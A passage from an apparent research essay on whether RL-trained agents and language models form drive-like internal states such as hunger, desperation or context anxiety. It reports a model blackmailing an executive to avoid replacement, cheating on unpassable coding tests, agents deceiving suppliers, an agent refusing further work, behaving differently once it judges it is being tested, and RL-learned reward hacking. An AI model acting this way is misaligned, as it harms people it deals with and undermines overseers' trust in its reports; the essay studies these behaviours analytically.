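A good fit is weak evidence by itself that the agent represents its energy. If energy falls steadily during every episode, a probe that tracks elapsed time will fit just as well. Researchers should therefore test the probe in new mazes where the agent starts half full or eats at irregular times. The probe should also outperform one fitted to an untrained copy of the network, because random weights preserve much of the information on the screen, often enough for a probe to recover the energy bar.

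Even after these checks, the probe may have found any of the following:

| What the network holds | Probe reading once the researcher hides the bar | Effect of lowering the internal level |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the bar | Disappears or freezes | No change in what the agent seeks |
| An estimate of the energy left | Keeps falling as the agent moves | Possibly no change |
| A need signal | Depends on whether the signal comes from the bar or from an estimate | The agent leaves the treasure and looks for food |

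Only the need signal resembles a drive, and a probe alone can't identify it. Hayes's *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) makes the general objection that an internal state can predict success without helping to cause it. *Interoceptive machine framework* similarly distinguishes internal variables that influence an agent's control from "passive telemetry", which only reports the agent's condition.

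To find out whether the agent uses the information, the researcher has to change it. The smallest change that makes the probe read a chosen level $e^*$ is

$$h' = h + \frac{e^* - \hat{e}}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In the example, lowering the reading from 60% to 10% changes the two activity values from 1 and 0.5 to 0.4 and −0.3, while the bar still shows 60%. If the agent then turns from treasure to food, the internal level affects what it seeks. Because the network receives the bar as input at every step, the researcher may have to hold the altered values in place.

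An intervention can also just damage the network. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers pushed a language model's activity along a line between joy and anger, and three raters who didn't know the direction agreed that the tone had shifted as intended. The joyful text stayed fluent, but the angry text collapsed into garbled profanity. Pushing the activity equally far in a random direction helps show whether an effect is specific to the chosen direction or would come from any disturbance.

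Even a clear result doesn't rule out planning, since an agent that pursues only treasure must stay alive to collect it. As in the survival-game test, the researcher would have to repeat the intervention after the agent has learned that running out is harmless, and again in an unrelated task.

### Agents whose designers supplied the signal

In *Neural Networks With Motivation*, Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2021) gave their networks the agent's needs as an explicit input. The agent moved around a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms, one each for water, food, sleep and play. Each need grew by 1 per step, up to a ceiling, while the agent was outside the room that met it. Entering that room earned a reward equal to the need and reset the need to zero.

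When the ceiling is high, an agent that hops between two rooms earns 1 per step, while one that loops through all four, spending three steps in each, averages 3.33 per step (9, 0 and 1 in each room). Networks that received the need levels learned to hop when the ceiling was low and to walk the loop when it was high.

In a control experiment, the rewards stayed the same but the network received zeros in place of the needs. Only one of 41 networks learned the loop, although the loop was the best strategy in most runs. Most hopped between two rooms, and 13 did worse than an agent moving at random.

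The agent that succeeded observed only its position. This was enough for it to follow a fixed loop and so meet all four needs regularly without any information about them. An agent that keeps itself well supplied may therefore have no internal signal of need.

Another network also received the ceiling as an input, and it switched strategy as soon as that input changed, without further training. It had trained on ceilings from 1 to 10, and at a ceiling of 15 it added a two-step stop to its loop, which raised its average reward slightly, to 3.36. The networks clearly used the signals about their needs, but the designers had supplied both those signals and the rewards that made them matter.

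Shuvaev and colleagues also compared a network with recordings from the ventral pallidum. In *Ventral pallidal regulation of motivated behaviors and reinforcement*, Soares-Cunha and Heinsbroek (2023) describe this brain region as a central hub for reward and motivation. Damage to it can cause apathy, and overactivity can cause addiction, according to Cashin-Garbutt's *Equipping artificial intelligence with motivation* (2021).

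Three mice learned that different tones predicted water, a puff of air or nothing. Water and air puffs came in separate blocks of trials. Of 149 recorded neurons, 55 became more active when the mouse expected water and less active when it expected a puff, while 19 did the opposite. The tone that predicted nothing was the same in both blocks, but the neurons' baseline activity differed between blocks, which suggests that baseline activity partly reflected the mouse's motivational state.

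The artificial network received the cue and a motivation input, which was +1 in water blocks and −1 in puff blocks, and learned to predict the value of the upcoming outcome. Its units also formed two opposed groups and a mixed one. Connections between the opposed groups help sustain the model's motivation-related activity when the inputs are missing. Shuvaev and colleagues hypothesize that the brain is wired in a similar way.

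The similarity in activity patterns is weak evidence about drives. Two opposed groups of units are clearly useful to a network that has to predict both good and bad outcomes and receives an input of opposite sign for each. The similarity doesn't show that the network seeks anything, and the network only made predictions in this task.

Sensing an internal state can improve an agent's behaviour even when that state is not the reward. In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), agents that received their own satiety as an input often paused in front of food before eating it. They stood still more than twice as much as agents without that input and wasted much less food. The two kinds of agents were trained separately, so the comparison shows that the satiety input helped agents learn a better strategy. Changing the satiety input of a single trained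 agent would test more directly whether that input controls when the agent eats.

In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) varied how clearly an agent could sense its needs. Hunger and thirst worsened at every step unless the agent found food or water, and either could kill it. A third need, relief from suffocation, became more urgent while the agent stood on water, giving it a reason to leave.

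The agent had four noisy channels for reading its body, including a dummy that carried no information about any need. With attention spread evenly, it read each channel correctly 65% of the time. It could instead focus on its most urgent need, which raised accuracy on that channel to 90% but lowered it to about 57% on the others. Focusing this way raised its survival rate from 19.9% to 41.4% across 11 layouts. An agent that focused on its least urgent need did worse than one with even attention.

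When the researchers kept the sharper signal out of the planning stage, about half the benefit disappeared, so the signal affected the agent's planning as well as its estimate of its body's state. But the researchers had built in the channels and a preference for keeping the body well supplied. The agent also used active inference rather than RL, meaning it picked actions expected to bring its observations close to preferred ones. The study shows how a need signal can work once an agent has one, but leaves open whether training would create it.

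### Signals that form during training

One way to rule out that a network simply copies a need from its input is to hide that need from the agent. *Inducing Functions through Reinforcement Learning without Task Specification* (2021) describes a survival environment in which the agent sees its hunger and sickness levels only at the first step and must then rely on images. Both levels depend on what the agent has seen and done since, so a network that tracks them has to compute its own estimate.

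Hayes tested agents that could see their energy. They had up to 40 steps to collect three resources on a 7-by-7 grid while avoiding three threats, and their observations of the resources and threats were noisy. Probes of the agents' activity early in an episode predicted whether they would later finish the task safely and efficiently. The best probe would rank a successful episode above an unsuccessful one about 80% of the time.

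Probes still detected low energy after Hayes removed the features that explicitly recorded it, so information about energy had spread to other parts of the network's activity. Since the agents saw their energy at every step, this information could still be a copy of that input in another form. Hayes then disturbed the agents' memory, senses and built-in energy-sensitive controls, which changed their behaviour, the probes' predictions or both. These disturbances affect much more than an energy estimate, so they don't show that the agents had learned a specific signal for needing food.

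In some survival tasks, the reward specifies the needs. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes ForageWorld, where an agent must manage its health, food, drink and energy. It earns 0.5 per step while all four are above half and loses 0.2 of that for each one that falls below. The researchers log the network's activity at every step, so ForageWorld is a good place to look for internal signals of these needs, but any signals found there would have an obvious source in the reward.

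*Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System* (Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven, 2025) comes closest to repeating the experiment on hunger cells. Its simulated foragers used up a stored resource as they moved and replenished it at scattered patches. An evolutionary algorithm selected the networks whose foragers ended with the most resource. There was no set point and no reward for staying near other foragers.

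When the researchers removed the patches, the foragers gathered, and the less resource they had stored, the more closely they gathered. A neighbour can be a sign that food is near, and a hungry forager has more reason to act on that sign. The researchers also found hidden units that responded to the stored amount. When the researchers held these units at values corresponding to lower reserves, in tests with two foragers, the foragers came together sooner.

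Here an internal signal of scarcity changed behaviour even though nobody had rewarded the foragers for regulating anything. This counts against the strongest form of the view that hunger-like variation needs a set point in the reward. It is much weaker evidence that RL turns useful means into lasting motivations. The networks were selected by evolution rather than RL, they received the stored amount as an input, and the stored resource was itself the goal rather than a means to it. The foragers also could not detect that the food was gone for good, so gathering may still have been a sensible way to look for it.

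Researchers have also located goals inside an RL agent. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identifies 11 channels, or groups of units, that track where the cheese is in a maze. The researchers could steer the agent towards a square of their choice by editing one of these channels. In 13-by-13 mazes, their measure of how likely the agent was to follow the path to that square averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited.

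Moving the cheese itself worked better than the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. A failed intervention can therefore mislead, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. The successful edits changed where the agent went, but not whether it sought cheese. To find a need signal, the researchers would have to make the agent ignore the cheese or give up another goal to get it.

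### Progress estimates in language models

For a language-model agent, the nearest equivalent of an energy level is the amount of text it can still produce. So far, researchers have mostly studied a related quantity, the agent's progress through a problem. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe can decode this progress from a model's hidden activity.

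A model's progress has no single correct value while it is still reasoning, because its final length isn't fixed. After 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), it is halfway through a 2,000-token answer but a quarter of the way through a 4,000-token one. The researchers therefore sampled several continuations from the same starting text to see how much the true value could vary.

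*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that probes can predict from the first few tokens of reasoning whether the solution will be right, even when the researchers control for the problem's difficulty. The paper concludes that models track their own progress. Probes can't establish this, because activity that reflects a good understanding of the problem would also predict success, whether or not the model uses an estimate of its own progress.

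A model could also represent how far it has got without representing how much of its budget remains, because the limit is set from outside. To test for a need signal, a researcher could change the model's internal estimate of its remaining budget while keeping any displayed token count the same. If the model then skipped checks, finished early or requested more tokens, the estimate would be affecting its behaviour.

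### Desperation and the shrinking budget

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) saw an emotion-like signal respond to a shrinking budget. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over the stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns common in neutral text. This gave them an "emotion vector", a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to a feeling such as desperation.

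In one long coding session, the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient because work remained. As it did so, the vector for "desperate" became more active and the vector for "happy" less active. The researchers drew such examples from the transcripts where each vector was most active, so this session shows that a tight token budget can activate the "desperate" vector, but not how often it does.

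Steering experiments show that the signal can change the model's behavior. In one scenario, the model plays a company's AI system that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering it slightly towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, while steering it away by the same amount lowered the rate to zero, as did steering it towards "calm".

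The drop in blackmail from 22% to zero when the signal was removed suggests that activity already present in the model was contributing. The rise is less informative, because adding a strong signal might force behaviour that the model would otherwise never show. Pushing the model towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so neither a general disturbance nor a negative mood explains the increase.

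In coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% at the strongest push away from "desperate" to about 70% at the strongest push towards it. The model could cheat under this influence without expressing distress in its text. Investigators who rely on a model's written reasoning, as they largely did after the July 2026 intrusion, could therefore miss this kind of cause.

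These results show that a readable signal can also affect behavior, at least for blackmail and cheating. The researchers also steered the model's stated preferences and its tendency to flatter users, but not its use of a token budget, so we still don't know whether desperation makes a model hurry or save tokens as its budget shrinks.

In one of the coding tasks, the desperation signal rose as the model's attempts failed and fell once a cheat had passed the tests, much as a drive rises and falls with a need. But desperation resembles Hull's general drive more than hunger because it isn't tied to a particular resource, and increasing it might make a model try harder at anything.

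A language model's emotion vectors don't always reflect the model's own situation. The vector for "desperate" also responds when a user has received an eviction notice, and the vector for "terrified" becomes more active as the dose of painkiller a user reports taking rises from safe to dangerous. Researchers found separate patterns for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's, but none reserved for the AI assistant's. Similarly, finding a representation of "hunger" in a language model would not show that the model needs anything.

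Hunger also lasts while an animal is doing something else, whereas these vectors mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more lasting state by training a probe on dialogues in which characters showed, hid or simply didn't express their feelings. The probe identified the right emotion in 39% to 83% of held-out examples, compared with about 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotion in them, probably because it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. A model may still retrieve an earlier emotion from the preceding text without keeping it continuously active.

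The model seems to have learned much of this machinery from human text, since the vectors also work in the version before post-training and the two versions respond similarly to the same prompts. Post-training made gloomy and brooding states more active and playful ones less active. In records of RL tasks, the vector for "panicked" became active when an interface broke or the data was inconsistent. Training may therefore have changed when the model uses emotional patterns it had already learned. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't show how much RL on long tasks contributed.

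## How training on language-model tasks differs from survival training

A simulated animal in a survival task earns reward by eating or staying alive, whereas a language model usually earns it by getting something right. In outcome-based RL, for example, a developer might give a model a programming task and up to 20 tool calls for running code or searching files. The model works until it submits a program, which the developer's tests score as 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Leftover calls don't add to the score, so training can teach the model to save calls only if saving them helps it write working programs.

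### One score for a whole attempt

*Environments as Scaffold* (Yuan, Jin and Cao, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and these differ because it picks its words partly at random. Each finished attempt gets a score, and the training algorithm compares that score with those of the rest of the group. The result, called the advantage, applies equally to every token the model wrote in that attempt. Training makes those tokens more likely in similar situations if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The algorithm skips text that came from the environment. For example, it doesn't train the model to produce the message "three calls left", but it does train what the model writes after reading it.

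Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, give the formula for GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is its score, $\mu$ is the group's mean score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores.

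Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the programming task. In four of them it saves some calls for a final check, and in the other four it spends them early:

| | Passed | Failed | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved calls | 3 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Spent them early | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |

Half the attempts pass, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, which gives the averages in the last column. Training makes saving more likely, although the developer never asked for it. If two attempts in each row had passed, both averages would be zero and training would not favour either.

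A single group can mislead, because even if saving made no difference, the savers would get at least three of the four passes by luck in about 24% of such groups. But they would get at most one pass equally often, so the effects cancel over many groups.

Dividing by $\sigma$ gives extra weight to rare successes. If only one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is about +2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. Training then strongly reinforces everything the model did in that one attempt, including things that had nothing to do with passing. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. At a success rate of 5%, this happens to about 66% of groups, which is one reason long, hard tasks are difficult to train on.

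The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so a behaviour that appears in all eight attempts gets an average advantage of zero. A model that has learned to limit its calls in every attempt may therefore keep doing so in tasks where more calls would help, because training has no attempt with more calls to compare against. Group comparison can create a useful tendency and then fail to remove it once it stops being useful, at least until the model happens to try something else.

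### Crediting the right step

This procedure also changes what a long horizon means. Discounting makes distant rewards count for little, but here the first token of a successful attempt gets as much credit as the last, so training can reinforce saving a call at the start. The horizon covers the whole attempt but ends with it, so calls that would be useful in the next attempt earn no credit.

Giving every action in an attempt equal credit is also crude. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on household tasks, such as finding an object and heating it, in a text-based world called ALFWorld. GRPO brought its success rate to about 77% on short tasks but only 54% on long ones. The researchers also compared actions that the model took in identical situations across different attempts. At the worst point in training, more than 40% of these actions had received a positive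 advantage in one attempt and a negative one in another, depending on what happened later. Between 39% and 47% of attempts completed at least one stage of the task but eventually failed, and they received the same score as attempts that had achieved nothing.

This gives mixed support to the view that training turns useful means into lasting wants. Outcome-based RL reinforces useful means, even very early ones, but the signal for each is noisy. It also can't distinguish between behaviors that always occur together. If the model writes a plan whenever it saves calls, both behaviors get the same credit, even if only the plan helps.

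Wang and colleagues' remedy is to reward milestones as well, such as picking up the right object. Actions shortly before a milestone get the most credit, which they can receive even if the attempt later fails. This raised success on long tasks from 53.5% to 92.9%. The researchers didn't test whether the trained model still pursues a milestone once it has become pointless. But if a developer counted "obtained more computing credits" as a milestone, the model would earn reward for obtaining them whether or not it finished the job. The higher success rate gives developers a practical reason to reward milestones, and doing so would make language-model training more like that of the homeostatic and curious agents, whose designers put the motive into the reward.

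### The conditions compared

Survival training and outcome-based RL differ in other ways that affect whether a drive could form:

| Condition | Survival training | Typical outcome-based RL on a language model | Which way the difference pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quantity that runs down | Food or energy falls, and the agent can restore it | Tokens, time or tool calls run down, but the model usually can't get more | Survival training favours seeking; language-model training favours thrift at most |
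| Death | Running out ends all further reward | An attempt ends when the model submits its answer, which is also how it earns its score | Survival training favours staying alive; language-model training favours finishing |
| Carry-over between episodes | Usually none, but one episode can include many meals | Usually none, and an attempt may contain a single job | Both discourage saving for the next episode; long survival episodes favour a reserve |
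| Timing of reward | Often at every meal or step | Once, at the end | Survival training can reinforce eating directly; language-model training reinforces a resource only through its effect on the result |
| Variety of tasks | One world with the same needs throughout | Many kinds of task, in which different resources help | Against an appetite for one resource, unless it helps in nearly all the tasks |
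| Starting point | A random network | A pretrained model that can already write about hunger, money and death | Towards survival-like behaviour copied from text; against new appetites, since the model can often work out when a resource helps |
| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | Usually none | Some algorithms include one | Against new drives, but in favour of keeping tendencies the model already had |

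Developers often add a charge for long answers, which strengthens the push towards thrift in the first row.

The row on death follows *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, which argues that an agent learns self-preservation and caution only if it can earn reward later in the same episode. If an action has a 10% chance of crashing the machine the agent runs on, an agent with one more point to earn loses 0.1 points on average from that risk, while an agent with fifty points still to come loses 5. Burda and colleagues' curious Atari agents fit this account, since they learned to avoid death only because staying alive led to parts of the game they hadn't seen.

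The essay argues from how RL works and reports no experiment of its own. Its argument also covers only what RL teaches, so a language model could still resist shutdown because it learned to do so from human text.

Training on varied tasks is less of a safeguard against a drive to collect resources than it seems. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, agents stopped over-collecting keys once about 10% of the training mazes had too many of them. Language models train on many tasks where money, for instance, has no use, but most of those tasks don't offer any money either. A geometry problem can't teach a model to leave spare credits alone, because it has no credits to take. The tasks that can teach this are those where the resource is available, has no use, and takes at least a little effort to collect.

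The penalty in the last row lowers the score of an attempt that the starting model would have been unlikely to produce. If training reached the ideal balance between score and penalty, the probability of an attempt $y$ would be

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability under the starting model, $R(y)$ is its score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Two attempts with the same score keep the relative odds they had before. So if saving calls has no effect on success, a model that saved twice as often as it spent freely before RL would do the same afterwards. A tendency learned from text can survive RL in this way without RL ever having rewarded it.

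Many algorithms, including the one Wang and colleagues use, also limit how much a single batch of attempts can raise or lower a token's probability. The limit slows learning, but the model can still change a lot over thousands of batches.

### A business that can go bankrupt

Long tasks with money, quotas or limited computing time recreate some of the conditions of survival. An agent running a shop for a year can go broke, and it needs this week's income to buy next week's stock. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several recent simulations of this kind, from online stores to a supermarket, in which the agent's decisions affect cash and stock long afterward.

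The best known is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the company Andon Labs. It gave language-model agents 500 dollars and a simulated vending machine that cost 2 dollars a day to run. The agents emailed suppliers, stocked the machine and set prices. A run ended early if the agent couldn't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

In one set of experiments, Backlund and Petersson varied the pressure on the agent, which resembles the test that varies deprivation. They ran each version five times with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agent sold far fewer items when it started with only 100 dollars. It sold slightly more when it started with 2,500 dollars, though the runs varied too much for a firm conclusion. When the researchers raised the fee to 5 dollars, every run ended before day 100. When they removed the fee, sales didn't rise, and the agent seemed to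 get stuck waiting day after day. The researchers suggest that it lacked the pressure of a recurring cost.

That last result could mean the agent acts like an animal that stops foraging when it is full, but it could also arise because an agent with no fee can idle forever without going bankrupt, so nothing cuts its unproductive runs short. The result with 100 dollars doesn't fit hunger well either, because a hungry animal works harder and the poorer agent sold less. But that agent also had less money to buy stock, so sales are a poor measure of its effort. The number of suppliers it contacted while it still had money would be a better one.

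The agents' breakdowns had little to do with how much money they had left. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock the machine before its order had arrived, wrongly concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure. It then reported the 2-dollar fee to the FBI as theft and refused to go on, with 476 dollars still in its account. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its "last few dollars" when it still had about half its starting money. Gemini 2.0 Flash, also convinced that it had failed, begged for something to do and later narrated its despair in the third person. These models seem to have responded to a story about a failing business, whereas an agent that regulated its money would respond to its balance. This fits the view that survival-like behaviour comes from human text.

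Those were the models of early 2025, and current ones are far better at the task. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, and models are scored only on their final bank balance. In mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 16,484 dollars, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 15,515, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Both results are well below the roughly 63,000 dollars that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make, a figure cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

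As models have improved, the benchmark has become less of a test of survival. Weak agents still risk bankruptcy, but the fee is a minor expense for strong ones. A year's fees come to $730, less than 5% of GPT-6 Astra's final balance, and even an agent that did nothing could pay the fee for 250 days from its starting money.

The benchmark also can't show that a model wants money for its own sake, because Andon Labs' prompt tells the model to maximize its bank balance. However, the agents vary a lot in what they are willing to do for that goal. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged these lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments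 into its notes.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, never lied and still made more money than any of the three. Lying is therefore a bad measure of how strongly a model pursues money. Since all the models had the same goal and rules, the differences between them presumably come from how their developers trained them. Andon Labs' tests can't separate the effects of RL from those of the rest of that training.

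Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628, and it identified the scenario as a test. According to the Chinese report, it reproduced details of the original paper and treated a supplier's collapse as a possible trap. It placed small orders and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods, although Andon Labs attributes only part of its low score to caution. A model that has identified the business as simulated has no reason to treat bankruptcy as a real threat, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act if the danger were real.

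Researchers could use Vending-Bench 2 to test for hoarding. Stock that the agent can't sell by the last day adds nothing to its score, so an agent planning for the score should let its storage empty as the year ends. An agent that had come to value stock for its own sake would keep ordering. To tell the two apart, researchers could check the orders from the last few weeks, since a ranking by final balance doesn't show the difference.

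The original benchmark was less suitable because unsold stock counted towards the score at its wholesale price. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most profitable run, stock kept building up in storage in a way that looked much like hoarding. Backlund and Petersson attributed this to mismanagement, since the agent ordered new products whenever the machine ran low and overlooked what it already had in storage.

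None of these runs trained the models. To test whether training can make a model pursue money for its own sake rather than as a means, a developer using Vending-Bench for RL would have to score something other than money, such as the share of customers who got what they wanted.

### How far trained tendencies spread

RL on one task can affect behaviour in others because the same network weights produce the model's answers in all of them. RL that makes a model check the budget in programming tasks may also make it check the budget when it books a flight. Experiments can measure how far such effects spread, and the most relevant ones study cheating.

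*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) tested language models in four "vulnerability games", each with a loophole that let a model earn more reward than it deserved. ("Capability-seeking" in the title describes training meant to make models more capable, not models that seek power.) The models often found the loopholes without being told to look for them. Some learned to act safely only when a situation looked like a test, or to claim too often that their answers were correct. Others copied text to do better on an automatic measure, or altered a score they could write to directly. In some cases, their ordinary task performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer who monitored only that would have missed the change.

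The exploits also spread, to a limited extent, to other settings and to models fine-tuned on the output of a model that had learned them. In several cases, an exploit was harder to remove from a model that had learned it through RL than from one that had learned it by imitation. This gives some support to the idea that RL leaves lasting tendencies. But the model trained by imitation may have learned the exploit less thoroughly, so RL itself may not be the reason it lasted.

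Yuan and colleagues describe a milder case. They trained models in environments that offered hints about the next step, then tested them without the hints. One version of Qwen3-4B did better on average than the same model trained without hints, but its score fell from 41% to 34% on tasks where the user had left out essential information. The researchers suspect that the hints made the model too ready to act when it should have asked a question. The effect was not consistent, since a version of the larger Qwen3-8B, trained with a different algorithm, rose from 27% to 34% on such tasks.

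Neither study is about resources. The exploits in the vulnerability games earn a better score, but they don't involve gathering anything the model could keep or run short of. A model that tries them on other tasks may do so because they might earn a better score there too. The games add to the maze experiments by providing evidence that RL-trained tendencies can carry over to other tasks in language models as well, which a resource drive would also have to do.

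## Token budgets, context limits and fatigue-like behaviour

In September 2025 the software company Cognition rebuilt Devin, its coding agent, around Anthropic's new model Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent's context window, the amount of text its model can take into account at once, fills up as the agent reads and writes. According to Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), the model sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that the window was nearly full, even when it had plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

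The model gave very precise estimates of how many tokens it had left, but they were consistently too low. Telling it to carry on at the start of the prompt wasn't enough, so Cognition repeated the reminder at the end. Cognition also switched to a test version of the model with a context window of 1 million tokens but capped use at 200,000, and the model then behaved normally.

An agent that has used 150,000 tokens has 50,000 left in a 200,000-token window but seems to have 850,000 left in a 1,000,000-token window. Cognition's cap made the real allowance the same in both cases, so the model was apparently responding to how many tokens seemed to remain rather than to how long it had been working.

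Anthropic had built Sonnet 4.5 to keep track of this limit, a feature advertised in *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the company's software adds the size of the window to every request and, after each tool call, adds a count of the tokens used and remaining. Switching on the larger window would therefore have changed a number that the model could read. The model would also have had correct figures to copy, which makes its precise underestimates harder to explain.

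These observations come from one developer, Cognition, which gives no number of runs and no comparison group. The version with the larger window may also have differed in other ways. Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its own tests of long coding tasks, so the early stopping is fairly well established, but its cause is not.

### How training could teach a model to stop early

When developers add a charge for long answers, a simple version of the reward is

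$$R = S - pL$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $L$ is the length of the attempt in thousands of tokens, and $p$ is the price per thousand. The price can decide which of two ways of working earns more on average:

| Attempt | Success rate | Reward at 0.02 per thousand | Reward at 0.005 per thousand | Reward if tokens are free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | 70% | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.70 |
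| 15,000 tokens | 80% | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.80 |

Suppose a longer attempt uses 10,000 more tokens than a shorter one and succeeds 10 percentage points more often. If success earns a reward of 1, the two break even at a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens. A model trained with a penalty of 0.02 learns to keep its attempts short. If a customer later runs it where tokens carry no penalty, it may act as if the old penalty still applied, because the prompt contains no information about the change. To the customer, this could look like laziness or fatigue.

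A hard limit fits Sonnet 4.5's behaviour better than a flat per-token penalty, which would make the model brief throughout instead of hurried as the window fills. Suppose an attempt scores zero if it overruns the window, and the model can either submit a rough fix that passes half the time or work on a thorough one that passes 80% of the time if it fits. If $q$ is the chance that it fits, continuing has an expected score of $0.8q$, which beats the rough fix only when $q$ is above 0.625. With most of the window free, $q$ might be 0.95, for an expected score of 0.76, but near the end $q$ might be 0.4, for a score of only 0.32. Training of this kind would reward wrapping up whenever few tokens remain.

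Training might also favour low estimates of the remaining tokens. A model that underestimates them hands in its work a bit early, but overestimating them can make it lose all its work. That would fit the errors Cognition saw, but it is a guess, and language models can also write exact-looking figures without calculating them.

After training, a developer may add software that summarizes older text whenever the context window fills up, so the agent can continue. Reaching the limit then does little harm, but the model may still follow the rule it learned when exceeding the limit meant failure.

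The model ran many commands at once early in a session and became more cautious near its context limit. Cognition suspects that training taught the model to anticipate how much text its tool calls would produce, but it didn't train the model and inferred this only from the model's behaviour.

### False budgets and missing ones

Researchers can test whether a model keeps economizing for no reason by stating a budget without enforcing it. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues did this with the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026). The model repaired 136 short Python programs, four times under each of five conditions. The budget was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

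| Sentence added to the prompt | Budget enforced | Runs that fixed the program | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| States the budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| None | Yes | 53.5% | 630 |
| Unrelated sentence | Yes | 60.7% | 602 |
| States the budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 |

In the second row, the model used about six times the budget it was given. It used 8% fewer tokens than with no stated budget, but it probably wasn't economizing. Runs without an enforced budget could continue up to a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens. Fifteen fewer runs reached that ceiling when the prompt stated a budget, which could account for the entire difference.

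However, the set-up gave the model few ways to stop early. Each turn asked for a complete program, and to end the run early, a model would have had to send three replies without code. Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, could declare its work finished. Nabi and colleagues also cite earlier findings that a stated budget shortens a model's reasoning on single questions with little loss of accuracy, so the false budget might have had more effect on a different task.

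The unrelated sentence told the model only that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations, yet it raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points over enforcing the budget silently. Some of the effect of reminders meant to keep a model from stopping early, such as Cognition's, may therefore come from adding any sentence at all. Nabi and colleagues also tried a countdown of remaining tokens on every turn, which produced almost the same success rate as an irrelevant line in the same place (58.0% against 58.7%).

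Other agents have the opposite problem and run out of tokens before they finish. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens to turn their abilities into reusable artifacts that take little compute to run, and many used them all without submitting. When the researchers removed the cut-off, some agents produced substantially better work. Most still did worse than the underlying language model answering directly, so the token limit explained only part of their poor performance.

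In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predict the resources a task will need. They recorded five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, working without a limit on four kinds of task. They then replayed each recording up to some point and asked the same model how much more it would need, or whether it could no longer finish within the budget. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the model underestimated more often than it overestimated. In failed attempts, models usually still predicted success after using 60% of the budget, and predicted failure only in the last fifth.

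Sonnet 4.5 underestimated how much of its budget it had left, an error that leads a model to stop too soon. The models in *BAGEN* instead underestimated how much more budget they would need, which leads them to carry on too long. A general feeling of running short would not predict this second error.

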